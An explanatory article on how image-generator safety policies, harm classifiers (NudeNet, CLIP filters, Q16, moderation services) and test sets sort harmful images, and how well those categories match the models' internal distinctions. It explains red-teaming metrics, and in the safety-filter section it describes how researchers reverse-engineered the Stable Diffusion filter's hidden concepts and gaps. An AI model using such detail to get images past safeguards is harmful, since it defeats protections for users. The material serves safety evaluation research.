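# Harm categories for generated images and how they compare with the distinctions image models make

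## How do image generators work, and what is a harm score?

A text-to-image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies that run these models sort the pictures they forbid into policy categories, including sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. They enforce these policies with classifiers, which are separate models that give each image a harm score, a number that estimates how harmful the image is. The generator works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the distinctions these vectors make between pictures may not match the policy categories.

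A picture of a bleeding forearm could show self-harm, an assault or a scene meant to shock, or it could be a slide from a first-aid course. Written rules distinguish these by the cause of the wound and the purpose of the picture. Microsoft's content filter rules for images rate wounds and surgical treatment as safe, a self-harm injury in recovery as low severity, and an act of self-harm as high severity. Adobe bars depictions of self-harm but makes an exception for medical resources. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, also has a "shocking" category that includes bodily fluids. A classifier often has only the pixels, which may not show what caused a wound. The generator starts from the words of the prompt, and its vector for "bleeding" may well be closer to "surgery" than to "suicide".

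### From prompt to picture

A typical current image generator has a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder (*Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, 2026). The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a vector that represents it. It can also produce one embedding for the whole prompt. That embedding has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open model that Park, Lee and Shim (2026) used for most of their safety experiments in *Keep It CALM*. Newer encoders are much larger. *Lens* (2026) describes a generator that takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters. In that system, another component first rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts, so the encoder may receive different text from what the user typed.

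The picture starts as noise, a grid of random numbers smaller than the final image. At each denoising step, the network takes in the grid, the current noise level and the embeddings, and predicts how to change the numbers to bring them a little closer to a picture that fits the prompt. After perhaps 50 steps, the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

In flow matching, the method behind both of the newer systems, the trainer mixes a clean picture x₀ with noise ε in the proportion (1 − σ) to σ, and the network learns to predict ε − x₀, the straight line from picture to noise. For example, if one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0, then at σ = 0.5 the mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 from 0.6 recovers the clean value of 0.2. During generation there is no clean picture to start from, and the early predictions are a blur of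 many possible pictures, so the model takes small steps and makes a new prediction at each one. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself but otherwise work in much the same way. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) likewise say that these models take many steps because removing all the noise at once is difficult.

Some products work differently. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive in an addendum to the model's system card, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Findings about denoising steps apply to such a model by analogy at best.

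### Directions and subspaces

The denoising network can make its prediction with the prompt or without it, because its trainers leave the prompt out of a random share of the examples. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced this trick, and the formula that goes with it is now standard:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \lambda\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

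The first term is the prediction without the prompt. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, which is multiplied by λ, the guidance scale. At λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at λ = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 the result goes past that prediction. If the predictions for one number in the grid are 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. Users choose scales above 1 because the picture then follows the prompt more closely, but Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025) warn in *Diffusion Models* that very large scales can wipe out fine detail.

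A direction is the difference between two vectors in a model, and it represents one concept. The bracket in the formula is an example, where the concept is the whole prompt. If the two prompts are "a bleeding forearm" and "a forearm", the difference roughly represents bleeding. Adding it moves the picture towards blood, and subtracting it moves the picture away. Safety guidance uses this idea to steer generation away from a harmful concept at each denoising step. Researchers also take such differences earlier, between two embeddings in the text encoder. These stay fixed, whereas a difference between two noise predictions changes from step to step because it depends on the half-finished picture.

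How well a direction represents its concept has to be measured. Maleki and Pourmoazemi derive the steering effect by assuming that the prediction is locally linear in the embedding, meaning that small changes in the embedding produce proportional changes in the prediction. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* cautions that, in general, there may be no classifier whose gradient would produce the guided prediction. So a generator's direction for violence and a classifier's score for violence are different objects, even if both have the same label.

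One direction is often not enough to represent a whole group of concepts, so researchers use a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. Suppose that an embedding space has a direction for blood and another, at right angles to it, for blades. Their combinations form a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. If the embedding of a bleeding forearm has 2 units of blood, 1 of blade and 2 of everything else, its squared length is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, and the plane accounts for 5 of that, or 56 percent. For a first-aid lesson with 2 units of blood, no blade and 4 units of everything else, the plane accounts for 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. A safeguard that removes the part of each embedding that lies in the plane takes the blood and the blade out of the forearm picture, but it also takes the blood out of the lesson, which the policy allows.

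Researchers compare two subspaces by measuring the angles between them. For two lines, this is the ordinary angle. Larger subspaces have several "principal angles", one per dimension. An angle is 0 degrees for a dimension that both subspaces share and 90 degrees for one where they have nothing in common.

### Scoring 1,000 images

Harm scores come in at least two kinds, confidence scores and severity scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives an example in which a frame from a war film gets confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and 0.001 for self-harm. The classifier is surer that a frame scoring 0.86 contains violence than one scoring 0.60, but the first frame isn't necessarily gorier. Microsoft's *Harm categories* guide describes a severity score, which rates how bad the consequences of showing an image would be and takes the values 0,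 2, 4 and 6 for images. A clear picture of a minor injury should get a high confidence score and a low severity score.

The system flags any image that scores above a set threshold. OpenAI's classifier flagged the war-film frame for violence but not for graphic violence. The company warns that customers who build their own rules on the scores may need to recalibrate those rules as the underlying model changes, so a threshold set last year may let through different images now.

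In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores 1,000 images for self-harm and flags those above 0.5. People also review all the images. A hundred of the harmless ones are safety-adjacent, meaning they are permitted but resemble harmful content, like the first-aid slide.

| People's verdict | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless, safety-adjacent | 27 | 73 | 100 |
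| Harmless, other | 18 | 782 | 800 |
| All images | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. That rate is 27 percent for the safety-adjacent images and about 2 percent for the rest, a gap that would not show up in a test set without first-aid slides.

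Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful images. If a cut-off of 0.8 left 60 correct flags and 15 false ones, precision would rise to 80 percent and recall would fall to 60 percent. Precision also depends on how common harm is in the batch. With only 10 harmful images in 1,000, the original classifier would catch 8 and raise about 50 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 14 percent.

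Kappa measures agreement between two labellers, people or machines, after allowing for chance. In the table, the classifier and the people agree on 935 of the 1,000 images. People call 10 percent of the images harmful and the classifier flags 12.5 percent, so two labellers assigning labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.875 = 80 percent. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. A classifier that flagged nothing would agree with people on 90 percent of the images but have a kappa of 0.

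Suppose the same 1,000 images came from red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it produce what it should not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose output a chosen classifier or judge counts as harmful. Here it is 12.5 percent, although people would judge 10 percent of the images harmful, and more than a third of the "successes" are harmless pictures. What can count as a success also depends on the classifier. Park and colleagues used a nudity detector for the attack success rates in their main comparison, so an image of a bleeding forearm would count as a failed attack.

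A harm score also depends on which outcomes are counted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of two models with prompts meant to provoke violations. For one model, 77.0 percent of cases produced a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent showed the user an unsafe image. The attack success rate is therefore about 1 percent, or about 23 percent if blocked attempts also count. OpenAI notes that its automated labels may contain errors.

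Some red-teaming methods learn from their own results by training to increase a number called the attack reward. This reward can be just a harm score, in which case a first-aid slide that scores 0.9 gets the same reward as a picture of real self-harm that also scores 0.9.

### Testing for a match

Three tests help to show whether a policy category matches something inside a generator: separability, shared structure and selective control.

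Separability is whether the model's vectors for a category can be told apart from those for harmless content. Researchers usually test it by training a simple classifier to divide embeddings with a flat boundary. In 768 dimensions, such a boundary can split almost any two short lists of terms, so the classifier must be tested on terms it wasn't trained on. Park and colleagues pooled seven categories and found that such a classifier caught 94.5 percent of new unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of ordinary harmless terms and 27.0 percent of safety-adjacent ones, which include "bleeding" and "first aid". Part of the problem is the lists themselves. Schramowski and colleagues, for example, include "blood" among the unsafe concepts that their safeguard steers away from.

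If an image model represents harm as a single concept, the subspaces for violence, hate and self-harm should share structure, meaning that they lie closer to each other than the subspaces for unrelated topics do. The angle between subspaces isn't enough to test this on its own, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions even randomly chosen subspaces are nearly at right angles. Park and colleagues therefore compared the harm categories with a set of unrelated harmless topics and a set of dog-breed groups, which are related. The harm categories were spaced much more like the unrelated topics than the dog-breed groups. An individual category could still be well defined, but this result gives little basis for a safeguard that treats all harm as one subspace.

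Selective control is the most demanding of the tests, since it involves changing the model's internal quantities and checking how the images change. Steering away from a category should reduce that category and leave the others alone. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from sexual content. The rate of harmful images fell from 67.2 to 3.2 percent on sexual prompts, and from 52.8 to 26.4 percent on violent prompts. Unless the violent prompts also contained a good deal of sexual content, the second drop is evidence against a match between the category and a distinction the model makes, because steering along a direction that represented only sexual content should have left violence unchanged.

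## Which kinds of harm do image policies name, and where did the lists come from?

Many of the categories that researchers use to test image generators come from the content policy OpenAI wrote for its image generator DALL-E. The policy named eleven kinds of unsafe image: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. OpenAI wrote it to tell customers what they could not make with DALL-E, and researchers then adopted it as a general account of what makes an image unsafe. *UnsafeBench* justifies this by saying that a benchmark needs one fixed definition, because people from different cultures disagree about what is unsafe, and that many earlier studies had already used this one. Those are good reasons to share a definition, but they don't show that the eleven categories are eleven different kinds of picture.

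OpenAI's policy defined its categories briefly. It described hate as "hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, comparing certain groups to animals/objects", along with anything else "expressing or promoting hate based on identity". A classifier can look for a symbol in an image, but whether the image promotes hate depends on how a person uses it, since the same symbol may appear on a flag in a history textbook. OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2024 to fit its individual services but kept the main categories.

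### From eleven categories to seven

Later research used part of the DALL-E policy's list through I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of test prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published with Safe Latent Diffusion, their method of safety guidance. Its seven categories are the first seven in the policy, from hate to illegal activity, in the same order. Schramowski and colleagues limited the set to pictures of "tangible acts", which probably explains why it omits deception, politics, health and spam, since a misleading health claim or a spam advert need not show anyone doing anything. They also warn that the seven categories are incomplete, differ between cultures and change over time.

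The labels in I2P come from searches of Lexica, a public gallery of generated images. The researchers chose 26 keywords and phrases to describe the seven categories, searched for each one, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 results. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts were left, some of them in several categories. So a "self-harm" prompt in I2P is one whose picture came up in a search for a self-harm term, and the prompt itself may contain nothing alarming.

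Schramowski and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make ten images for each prompt. They reported that 40 percent of the images from self-harm prompts were inappropriate, compared with 35 percent for sexual prompts and 52 percent for shocking ones. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. One detected objectionable content in general and the other detected exposed genitalia, so a nude generated from a self-harm prompt would have counted towards the 40 percent even if it showed no self-harm. The categories therefore describe the prompts, and are a much less reliable guide to what the images showed.

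The same researchers also used the DALL-E policy, among others, as a model for the text that specifies what their safeguard should avoid. That text has 20 terms. Some are policy categories, such as hate and harassment, others are things one could point to, such as weapons, and a few are as general as "suffering" and "harm". The test prompts come from searches based on much the same vocabulary. Because the policy shaped both the safeguard and the test, a good result is useful evidence about the safeguard but weak evidence that the policy categories match anything the generator would distinguish by itself.

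*UnsafeBench* used all eleven categories and had people check the search results. It split the policy's definitions into keywords and used a language model to generate ten more examples per category, which gave 158 search terms. Searching Lexica and LAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the web, returned 12,932 pictures. People labelled 4,048 of them unsafe and 6,098 safe, and the other 2,786 were too blurred or unclear to judge. Fewer than a third of the pictures found with "unsafe" keywords were unsafe, so matching a category's keywords is not enough to show that an image belongs in it.

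### Lists built in other ways

Unlike the DALL-E policy, which began with what a company wanted to forbid, Unsafe Diffusion, a 2023 research project, began with what the generators produce. It arrived at five categories by grouping generated images: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. Self-harm has no category of its own, and a picture of it would presumably fall under disturbing or violent. The advantage of this approach is that every category corresponds to pictures somebody has seen. However, the categories depend heavily on the prompts, because a harm that nobody asked the generators for would never form a group.

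In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) kept four of those five kinds (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) and reused some of the project's prompts. Their method adds a trained vector, known as a soft prompt, to the end of the user's prompt to steer the generator towards a safe version of the request. They train one vector per category and then join the vectors together, because they argue that unsafe concepts differ so much in meaning that a single vector trained on all of them would receive conflicting corrections and learn none of them well. Self-harm appears only in a later experiment, as an example of a new concept that the system can take on without retraining the rest. That is a sensible test of the engineering, but it makes self-harm an optional addition, whereas the DALL-E policy gives it its own heading.

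Microsoft's content filter also has only four categories, though different ones: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. Much of the detail is in the severity levels, which separate surgery from self-harm without needing a "medical" or "shocking" category. Customers can choose how much to allow within each category.

T2ISafety, a research benchmark, is at the other extreme, with 44 categories arranged under 12 tasks and three domains: toxicity, fairness and privacy. The last two cover stereotyping and the use of people's likenesses, which the older lists mostly leave out. T2I-RiskyPrompt, a collection of risky prompts, also groups narrow categories under broad ones. A hierarchy lets researchers report one figure for violence and then break it down by narrower category. Someone still has to decide where each narrow category belongs, and self-harm could reasonably go under violence,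 disturbing content or neither.

The table compares six of these lists. The last column has the nine headings under which OpenAI reports test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5. A dash means the list has no category of that kind, although its makers may cover such images under another heading.

| Kind of harm | DALL-E policy | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | PromptGuard | Microsoft | OpenAI, Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
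| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexual | Sexually explicit | Sexual | Sexual | Sexual |
| Violence | Violence | Violence | Violent | Violent | Violence | Violence / gore; extremism |
| Shock or disgust | Shocking | Shocking | Disturbing | Disturbing | – | Gore, under violence |
| Hate | Hate | Hate | Hateful | – | Hate and fairness | Hate |
| Attacks on a person | Harassment | Harassment | – | – | – | Abuse (nearest heading) |
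| Self-harm | Self-harm | Self-harm | – | – (added in a later test) | Self-harm | Self-harm |
| Crime | Illegal activity | Illegal activity | – | – | – | Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing |
| Politics | Political | – | Political | Political | – | Political |
| Misleading content | Deception; health; spam | – | – | – | – | Partly under "other" |

Only sexual content and violence have a heading in all six lists. One picture can also fit several rows. For example, a realistic image of a politician being beaten up, made to pass as a news photograph, could count as violence, harassment, politics or deception under the DALL-E policy. It could count as violent or political under PromptGuard's list, but only as violence under Microsoft's. A researcher who switches lists can therefore get a different rate of "violent" images from the same set.

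### What OpenAI reports now

The categories a company chooses also determine which failures outsiders can see. OpenAI reports results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 both overall and by category, and the results vary widely between categories. Of the prompts meant to provoke sexual images from the model called Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent, and 10.4 percent ended in a safe picture. In the other eight categories, the safeguards blocked between 9 and 25 percent of prompts, and between 73 and 90 percent ended in a safe picture.

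OpenAI does not explain the gap. Perhaps the model can easily turn a violent request into a harmless scene but has no comparable way of toning down a sexual one. The safeguards may also stop sexual requests earlier. The figures cannot settle this, because the "blocked" column includes prompts that the system refused before generating an image. They do show that a pooled figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In a test with equal numbers of sexual and hate prompts, the safeguards would block about half (the average of 89.1 and 11.9 percent), although neither category has a rate near that.

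The share of prompts that got an unsafe image past the safeguards ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86 percent for wrongdoing. Small differences between these rates mean little. The previous model, Images 2.0, had a rate of 2.56 percent for extremism, but the percentages in that row are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the drop to zero may reflect a single image. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in any category between the new models and the old one in unsafe images shown.

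OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports only pooled results. A grading model judged each image by the consensus of ten verdicts and found that 685 of 3,112 broke the policy. The safeguards caught 658 of those and missed 27. In the model's "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before it draws, 464 of 6,944 images broke the policy and the safeguards missed 58. About 99 percent of the output was safe in both modes. Images made in thinking mode broke the policy far less often, but the safeguards missed a larger share of those that did (12.5 percent, against 3.9). These totals don't show people outside the company whether the misses were mostly gore, mostly self-harm or something else. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which came out in November 2026.

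In both the 2.0 and the 2.5 card, OpenAI describes moving away from "raw taxonomy-matching" towards judging the risk that an output does real harm. The idea goes back at least to March 2025, when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained that the new rules shifted from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

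Jang described how OpenAI applied this approach. Swastikas can appear in lessons and cultural settings, so the company decided against a complete ban and worked on ways to recognise harmful uses. An earlier model had refused to make a person look heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, and Jang thought these refusals implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. The company set up an opt-out list for public figures so that it would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. But it chose the stricter rule whenever young people were involved.

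Jang mainly argues that people notice the harm an image might do more readily than the value lost by banning it. Staff at an AI company can easily imagine a cruel meme, but nobody counts the jokes, lessons and designs that a ban prevents, because they never come into existence. She expected some readers to see the change as a lowering of safety standards, and rejected that reading. The essay has examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show how many harmful pictures the looser rules let through. Enforcing a rule against swastikas requires a way to detect them, but enforcing a rule against harmful uses of swastikas requires knowing who is using the picture and why, and much of that is outside the image. OpenAI has since moved some way towards looking for this information. The 2.0 card describes a monitoring model trained to reason about content policies, and the 2.5 card describes one trained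 to reason about "prompt intent" as well.

### Five or more ways of sorting

The move from symbols to uses makes it clearer that the lists' categories have always rested on different criteria. "Sexual" and "violence" mostly concern what the picture depicts, while hate and harassment depend on who the target is. An insulting caricature might be harassment if it shows a classmate and hate if it mocks a religion, even though the two drawings could be nearly the same. Whether the classmate agreed to it also matters, and the image doesn't show that.

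Whether an image counts as deception or spam depends on its maker's intent. The same photorealistic picture of a flooded street could illustrate a novel or deceive people in a fake appeal for donations. "Shocking" and "disturbing" depend on the viewer's reaction. So does the general definition behind I2P, which covers anything that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety, and could include a photograph of a large spider for some people. "Illegal activity" depends on local law, so a picture of someone smoking cannabis can fall into the category in one place but not in another.

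OpenAI's newer headings add further criteria. Its "other" category covers religious figures, religious satire and compromising pictures of real people. It also covers jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around the safeguards) and requests that include an image. Those last two are defined by how the user asked rather than by what is in the result.

OpenAI has also had to write a rule about what a viewer could learn from a picture. When testing Images 2.0, it requested images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the results were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI responded with a biological-risk policy specifically for images and checked its monitor on 772 images of that kind. Unlike gore or pornography, such an infographic might look like a page from a chemistry textbook.

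A single definition can also mix criteria. The DALL-E definition of hate includes a thing in the picture (a symbol), a way of portraying people (a stereotype or a comparison with animals) and a purpose (promoting hate). An image could meet any one of these without the others. The images that fit the definition are therefore unlikely to all share one visual feature, and a generator probably doesn't have one direction for them.

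How researchers handle overlapping categories affects the data. In *UnsafeBench*, annotators first decided whether an image was unsafe and then gave each unsafe image the one category it most clearly violated, so an image of a racist attack went under either violence or hate. Different choices would have changed the totals for both categories and any classifier trained on the labels. I2P allows a prompt to have several categories, which keeps more information but means that the categories share examples. Researchers who find that a model treats violence and hate as similar then have to check how much of the similarity came from the shared examples.

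### Why companies keep the lists

Companies still need these lists for purposes that have little to do with how a generator represents pictures, most clearly for complying with the law. Some images are illegal even to possess, and child sexual abuse material is the main example. The ethics board for *UnsafeBench* approved the project on the understanding that annotators would not see such images, and the researchers stated that their dataset had none. A legal category like this needs its own procedures even if a model's vectors for these images are close to its vectors for permitted ones. OpenAI runs several separate sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors.

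Another reason for using categories is that different products need different rules. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits, and they offer their safeguard in four strengths. The weakest usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves more serious injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. An artist may accept those results, but a parent probably won't. Categories let a company make such choices one at a time, for instance by allowing stage blood in a tool for film-makers while keeping its limits on sexual content. PromptGuard's separate vectors also allow this, since a company can install only the ones it wants.

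According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, or about 570 million a day. If a human reviewer spent ten seconds on each, the company would need nearly 200,000 people working eight-hour shifts seven days a week. Machines therefore have to do nearly all of the sorting, which requires written rules. The few cases that reach people are easier to handle if they are already labeled, because specialists in self-harm and in extremism look for different things.

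Users can also learn from labels what went wrong. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about excessive blocking, a developer asked for six images and received none. The error message they quoted included the category, "sexual", and showed that the block happened after the system had made the output. The developer thought the filter was far too strict. Because they knew the category and the stage, they could at least dispute a particular decision, which would have been much harder if they had known only that the request was judged unsafe.

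## How does a classifier turn an image into a harm score?

A label like "sexual" in that developer's error message usually comes from a classifier, but classifiers with the same label can compute very different things. One may detect bare skin while another compares the whole picture with a phrase, so they make different mistakes.

### Detecting body parts

NudeNet, a free tool that many researchers use to count nude images, has two parts, and "NudeNet" results in a paper could come from either. The classifier marks a whole image as explicit or not, and was trained on about 160,000 automatically labeled images, according to *UnsafeBench*. The detector looks for body parts and returns a label, a confidence score and a box for each one it finds, with the box given as four numbers that locate the part in the image. In an example on PyPI, the public index of Python software, an exposed belly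 has a score of 0.80 and a female face has a score of 0.79. The default detector is a small YOLOv8 network, a standard design for finding objects, and works at 320 by 320 pixels, according to the copy of its documentation on Socket.

The detector has 18 labels, all listed in notAI-tech's *Lightweight Nudity Detection*. They include feet, armpits, faces, and covered as well as exposed body parts, so getting a harm score requires someone to choose which labels count and how confident a detection must be. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) set the confidence threshold at 0.6 and counted detections of nude body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. Their steering method cut the total from 612 to 105 for one version of the generator Flux.1. A single image can add several detections to the total.

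A body-part detector does not account for context. It gives an exposed breast the same label in a breastfeeding leaflet as in pornography, and a sexual act between two clothed people may produce no labels that count as nudity. It also labels male and female breasts separately, so a researcher has to decide whether a shirtless man counts as nude.

### Comparing an image with a list of concepts

Many other small classifiers start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on more than 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In training, it learns to match each image in a batch with the right text, which brings the embedding of a picture close to the embedding of its caption. Researchers can then measure how well any phrase fits any picture by taking the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, x and c:

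$$\cos(x, c) = \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion applies this measure to each finished picture. It computes the picture's CLIP embedding and compares it with fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, and the code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* turns the comparison into a score:

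$$s_i = \cos(x, c_i) - t_i + a$$

Here tᵢ is the threshold for concept i, and a is an adjustment that is normally zero. If any score is above zero, the filter blocks the picture.

The developers published the concepts as vectors without the words behind them, saying they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) identified the words by embedding long word lists and looking for matches. All the blocked concepts concerned nudity or sex, and none covered violence or gore. The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22. The one for "nude" is 0.19, which corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so an image's vector can be nearly at right angles to the one for "nude" and still count as too close.

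In a walk-through of the code, Boykis (2022) counts 17 concepts in the filter, whereas *UnsafeBench* counts 20. The 17 are the concepts that can block a picture. The other three describe young children, and a match with any of them only sets the adjustment to 0.01, which makes the filter slightly stricter on the 17. A picture of a child at a birthday party can therefore match all three and still pass.

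The filter also reflects associations that nobody chose. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight of them. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP places pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), perhaps because of the text that accompanied such pictures online. The filter also blocked some abstract images, and Boykis had a picture of dolphins blocked.

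### Comparing an image with "positive" and "negative"

Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, uses two text embeddings. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which covers inappropriate content in the same broad sense as I2P. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16 to help people answer that question for datasets too large to check by hand.

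They began with two sentences, one describing an image as about something positive and the other as about something negative. They embedded both with CLIP and then adjusted the two embeddings to separate a set of labelled images, while leaving CLIP itself unchanged. The adjusted vectors no longer correspond exactly to any sentence. To score an image, Q16 takes its cosine similarity with each vector and applies a softmax, a formula that turns the two similarities into shares that add up to 1:

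$$p_{\text{neg}} = \frac{e^{\cos(x,\, z_{\text{neg}})}}{e^{\cos(x,\, z_{\text{neg}})} + e^{\cos(x,\, z_{\text{pos}})}}$$

The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people had rated 2,941 pictures. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as negative examples and the 712 above 3.5 as positive ones. They left out the remaining 43 percent, so Q16 was trained without borderline pictures, though it still classifies every such picture as positive or negative. It needed only about 60 training pictures to exceed 90 percent accuracy. This suggests that CLIP had already learned most of the distinction from the web and that the ratings mainly helped to locate it within the model.

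An image of a bleeding forearm on a first-aid slide shows how the two rules work. The similarities are invented, but the filter's thresholds are real. Suppose the slide's similarity with "nude" is 0.185, against a threshold of 0.19, and its similarities with the other 16 concepts are further below their thresholds. Its "nude" score is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, so the filter lets it through. If the forearm is visibly a child's, the similarity with "young child" might be 0.225, which is over that concept's threshold of 0.22. The adjustment then raises the "nude" score to 0.005, and the filter blocks the slide as sexual content.

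For Q16, suppose the slide has a similarity of 0.24 with the negative vector and 0.20 with the positive one. The formula gives a negative share of 0.51, so Q16 labels the slide inappropriate. Classifiers of this kind often multiply the similarities by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 100, the same slide would score 0.98. The label is the same either way, since it depends only on which similarity is larger, but a researcher who used the score as a measure of harm would think the slide much more harmful with the constant.

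Q16 groups cruelty, discrimination, degradation and much else into a single negative class, so it can't show which policy category, such as self-harm, an image falls under. When Schramowski and colleagues ran a stricter version on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it flagged 40,501. The most common kinds were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but the list also included 554 ticks and 397 spiders. The researchers warned that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the pictures, and they advised dataset makers to review the flagged images rather than delete them automatically.

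Later researchers have often relied on classifiers instead of looking at the images themselves. According to *UnsafeBench*, they commonly count a generated image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, as in the I2P tests of Stable Diffusion. The two classifiers together cover more kinds of harm than either does alone, but combining their results into one yes-or-no answer discards the little information they gave about the kind of harm.

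### One classifier per category

The multi-headed classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* does give each category its own score. It computes a CLIP embedding x for the image and passes it to five "heads", one for each of the project's categories. A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

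$$p_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

The weights wₖ and the constant bₖ belong to category k, and σ is the conversion function. The heads work independently, so a picture can be classified as both violent and hateful. The first-aid slide might score 0.35 for violent and 0.80 for disturbing (again, invented numbers). A picture of real self-harm could get similar scores, because there is no self-harm head.

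Q16 influenced the choice of heads. For *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) generated 12,141 pictures from prompts likely to produce unsafe ones, and used Q16 to choose which pictures to group into categories. A kind of harm that Q16 tended to miss was therefore less likely to get a head. The training set had only 800 labelled pictures, all from image generators.

The labels for each head also affect what it learns. *UnsafeBench* trained its own 11 heads, one per category of the DALL-E policy, with images from the other ten categories labeled as safe for each head. Because each unsafe image had only one category, an image of a racist attack labeled as hate would have taught the violence head that such images aren't violent. A head trained this way learns where the annotators drew the line between categories, so two heads can seem more distinct than the images in their categories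 are.

The Stable Diffusion filter, Q16 and these heads all score images from CLIP embeddings, so each must give two pictures with the same embedding the same score, whatever its training data. More training can help a classifier detect a faint distinction in the embedding, but not one that CLIP never recorded. Agreement between Q16 and the multi-headed classifier is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated classifiers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts, so if its internal distinctions match Q16's scores, part of the match may come from their shared use of CLIP.

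### Moderation services

A moderation service runs the classifier on its provider's servers and returns only the results. OpenAI's service is free, and *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used it to score generated images. *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes the service's current model as a classifier derived from GPT-4o, which would make it independent of the CLIP family. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data as a mixture of expert labels, synthetic examples and real-world material without users' identities.

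A developer sends text, an image or both. The service returns an overall flag, a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score for each of 13 categories, and a note of whether the category's score applies to the text, the image or both. Only six of the 13 categories accept images, according to OpenAI's current guide:

| Kind of harm | Text and images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexual/minors |
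| Violence | Violence; violence/graphic | – |
| Self-harm | Self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | – |
| Hate | – | Hate; hate/threatening |
| Harassment | – | Harassment; harassment/threatening |
| Crime | – | Illicit; illicit/violent |

If a developer sends an image alone, the text-only categories return a score of 0, which looks the same as a very confident "no". A hateful cartoon and a picture of a teapot both get a hate score of 0. If a researcher averages all 13 scores, or reports that a generator's images scored zero for hate, the result includes categories that the service doesn't check in images. OpenAI does offer approved organisations a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

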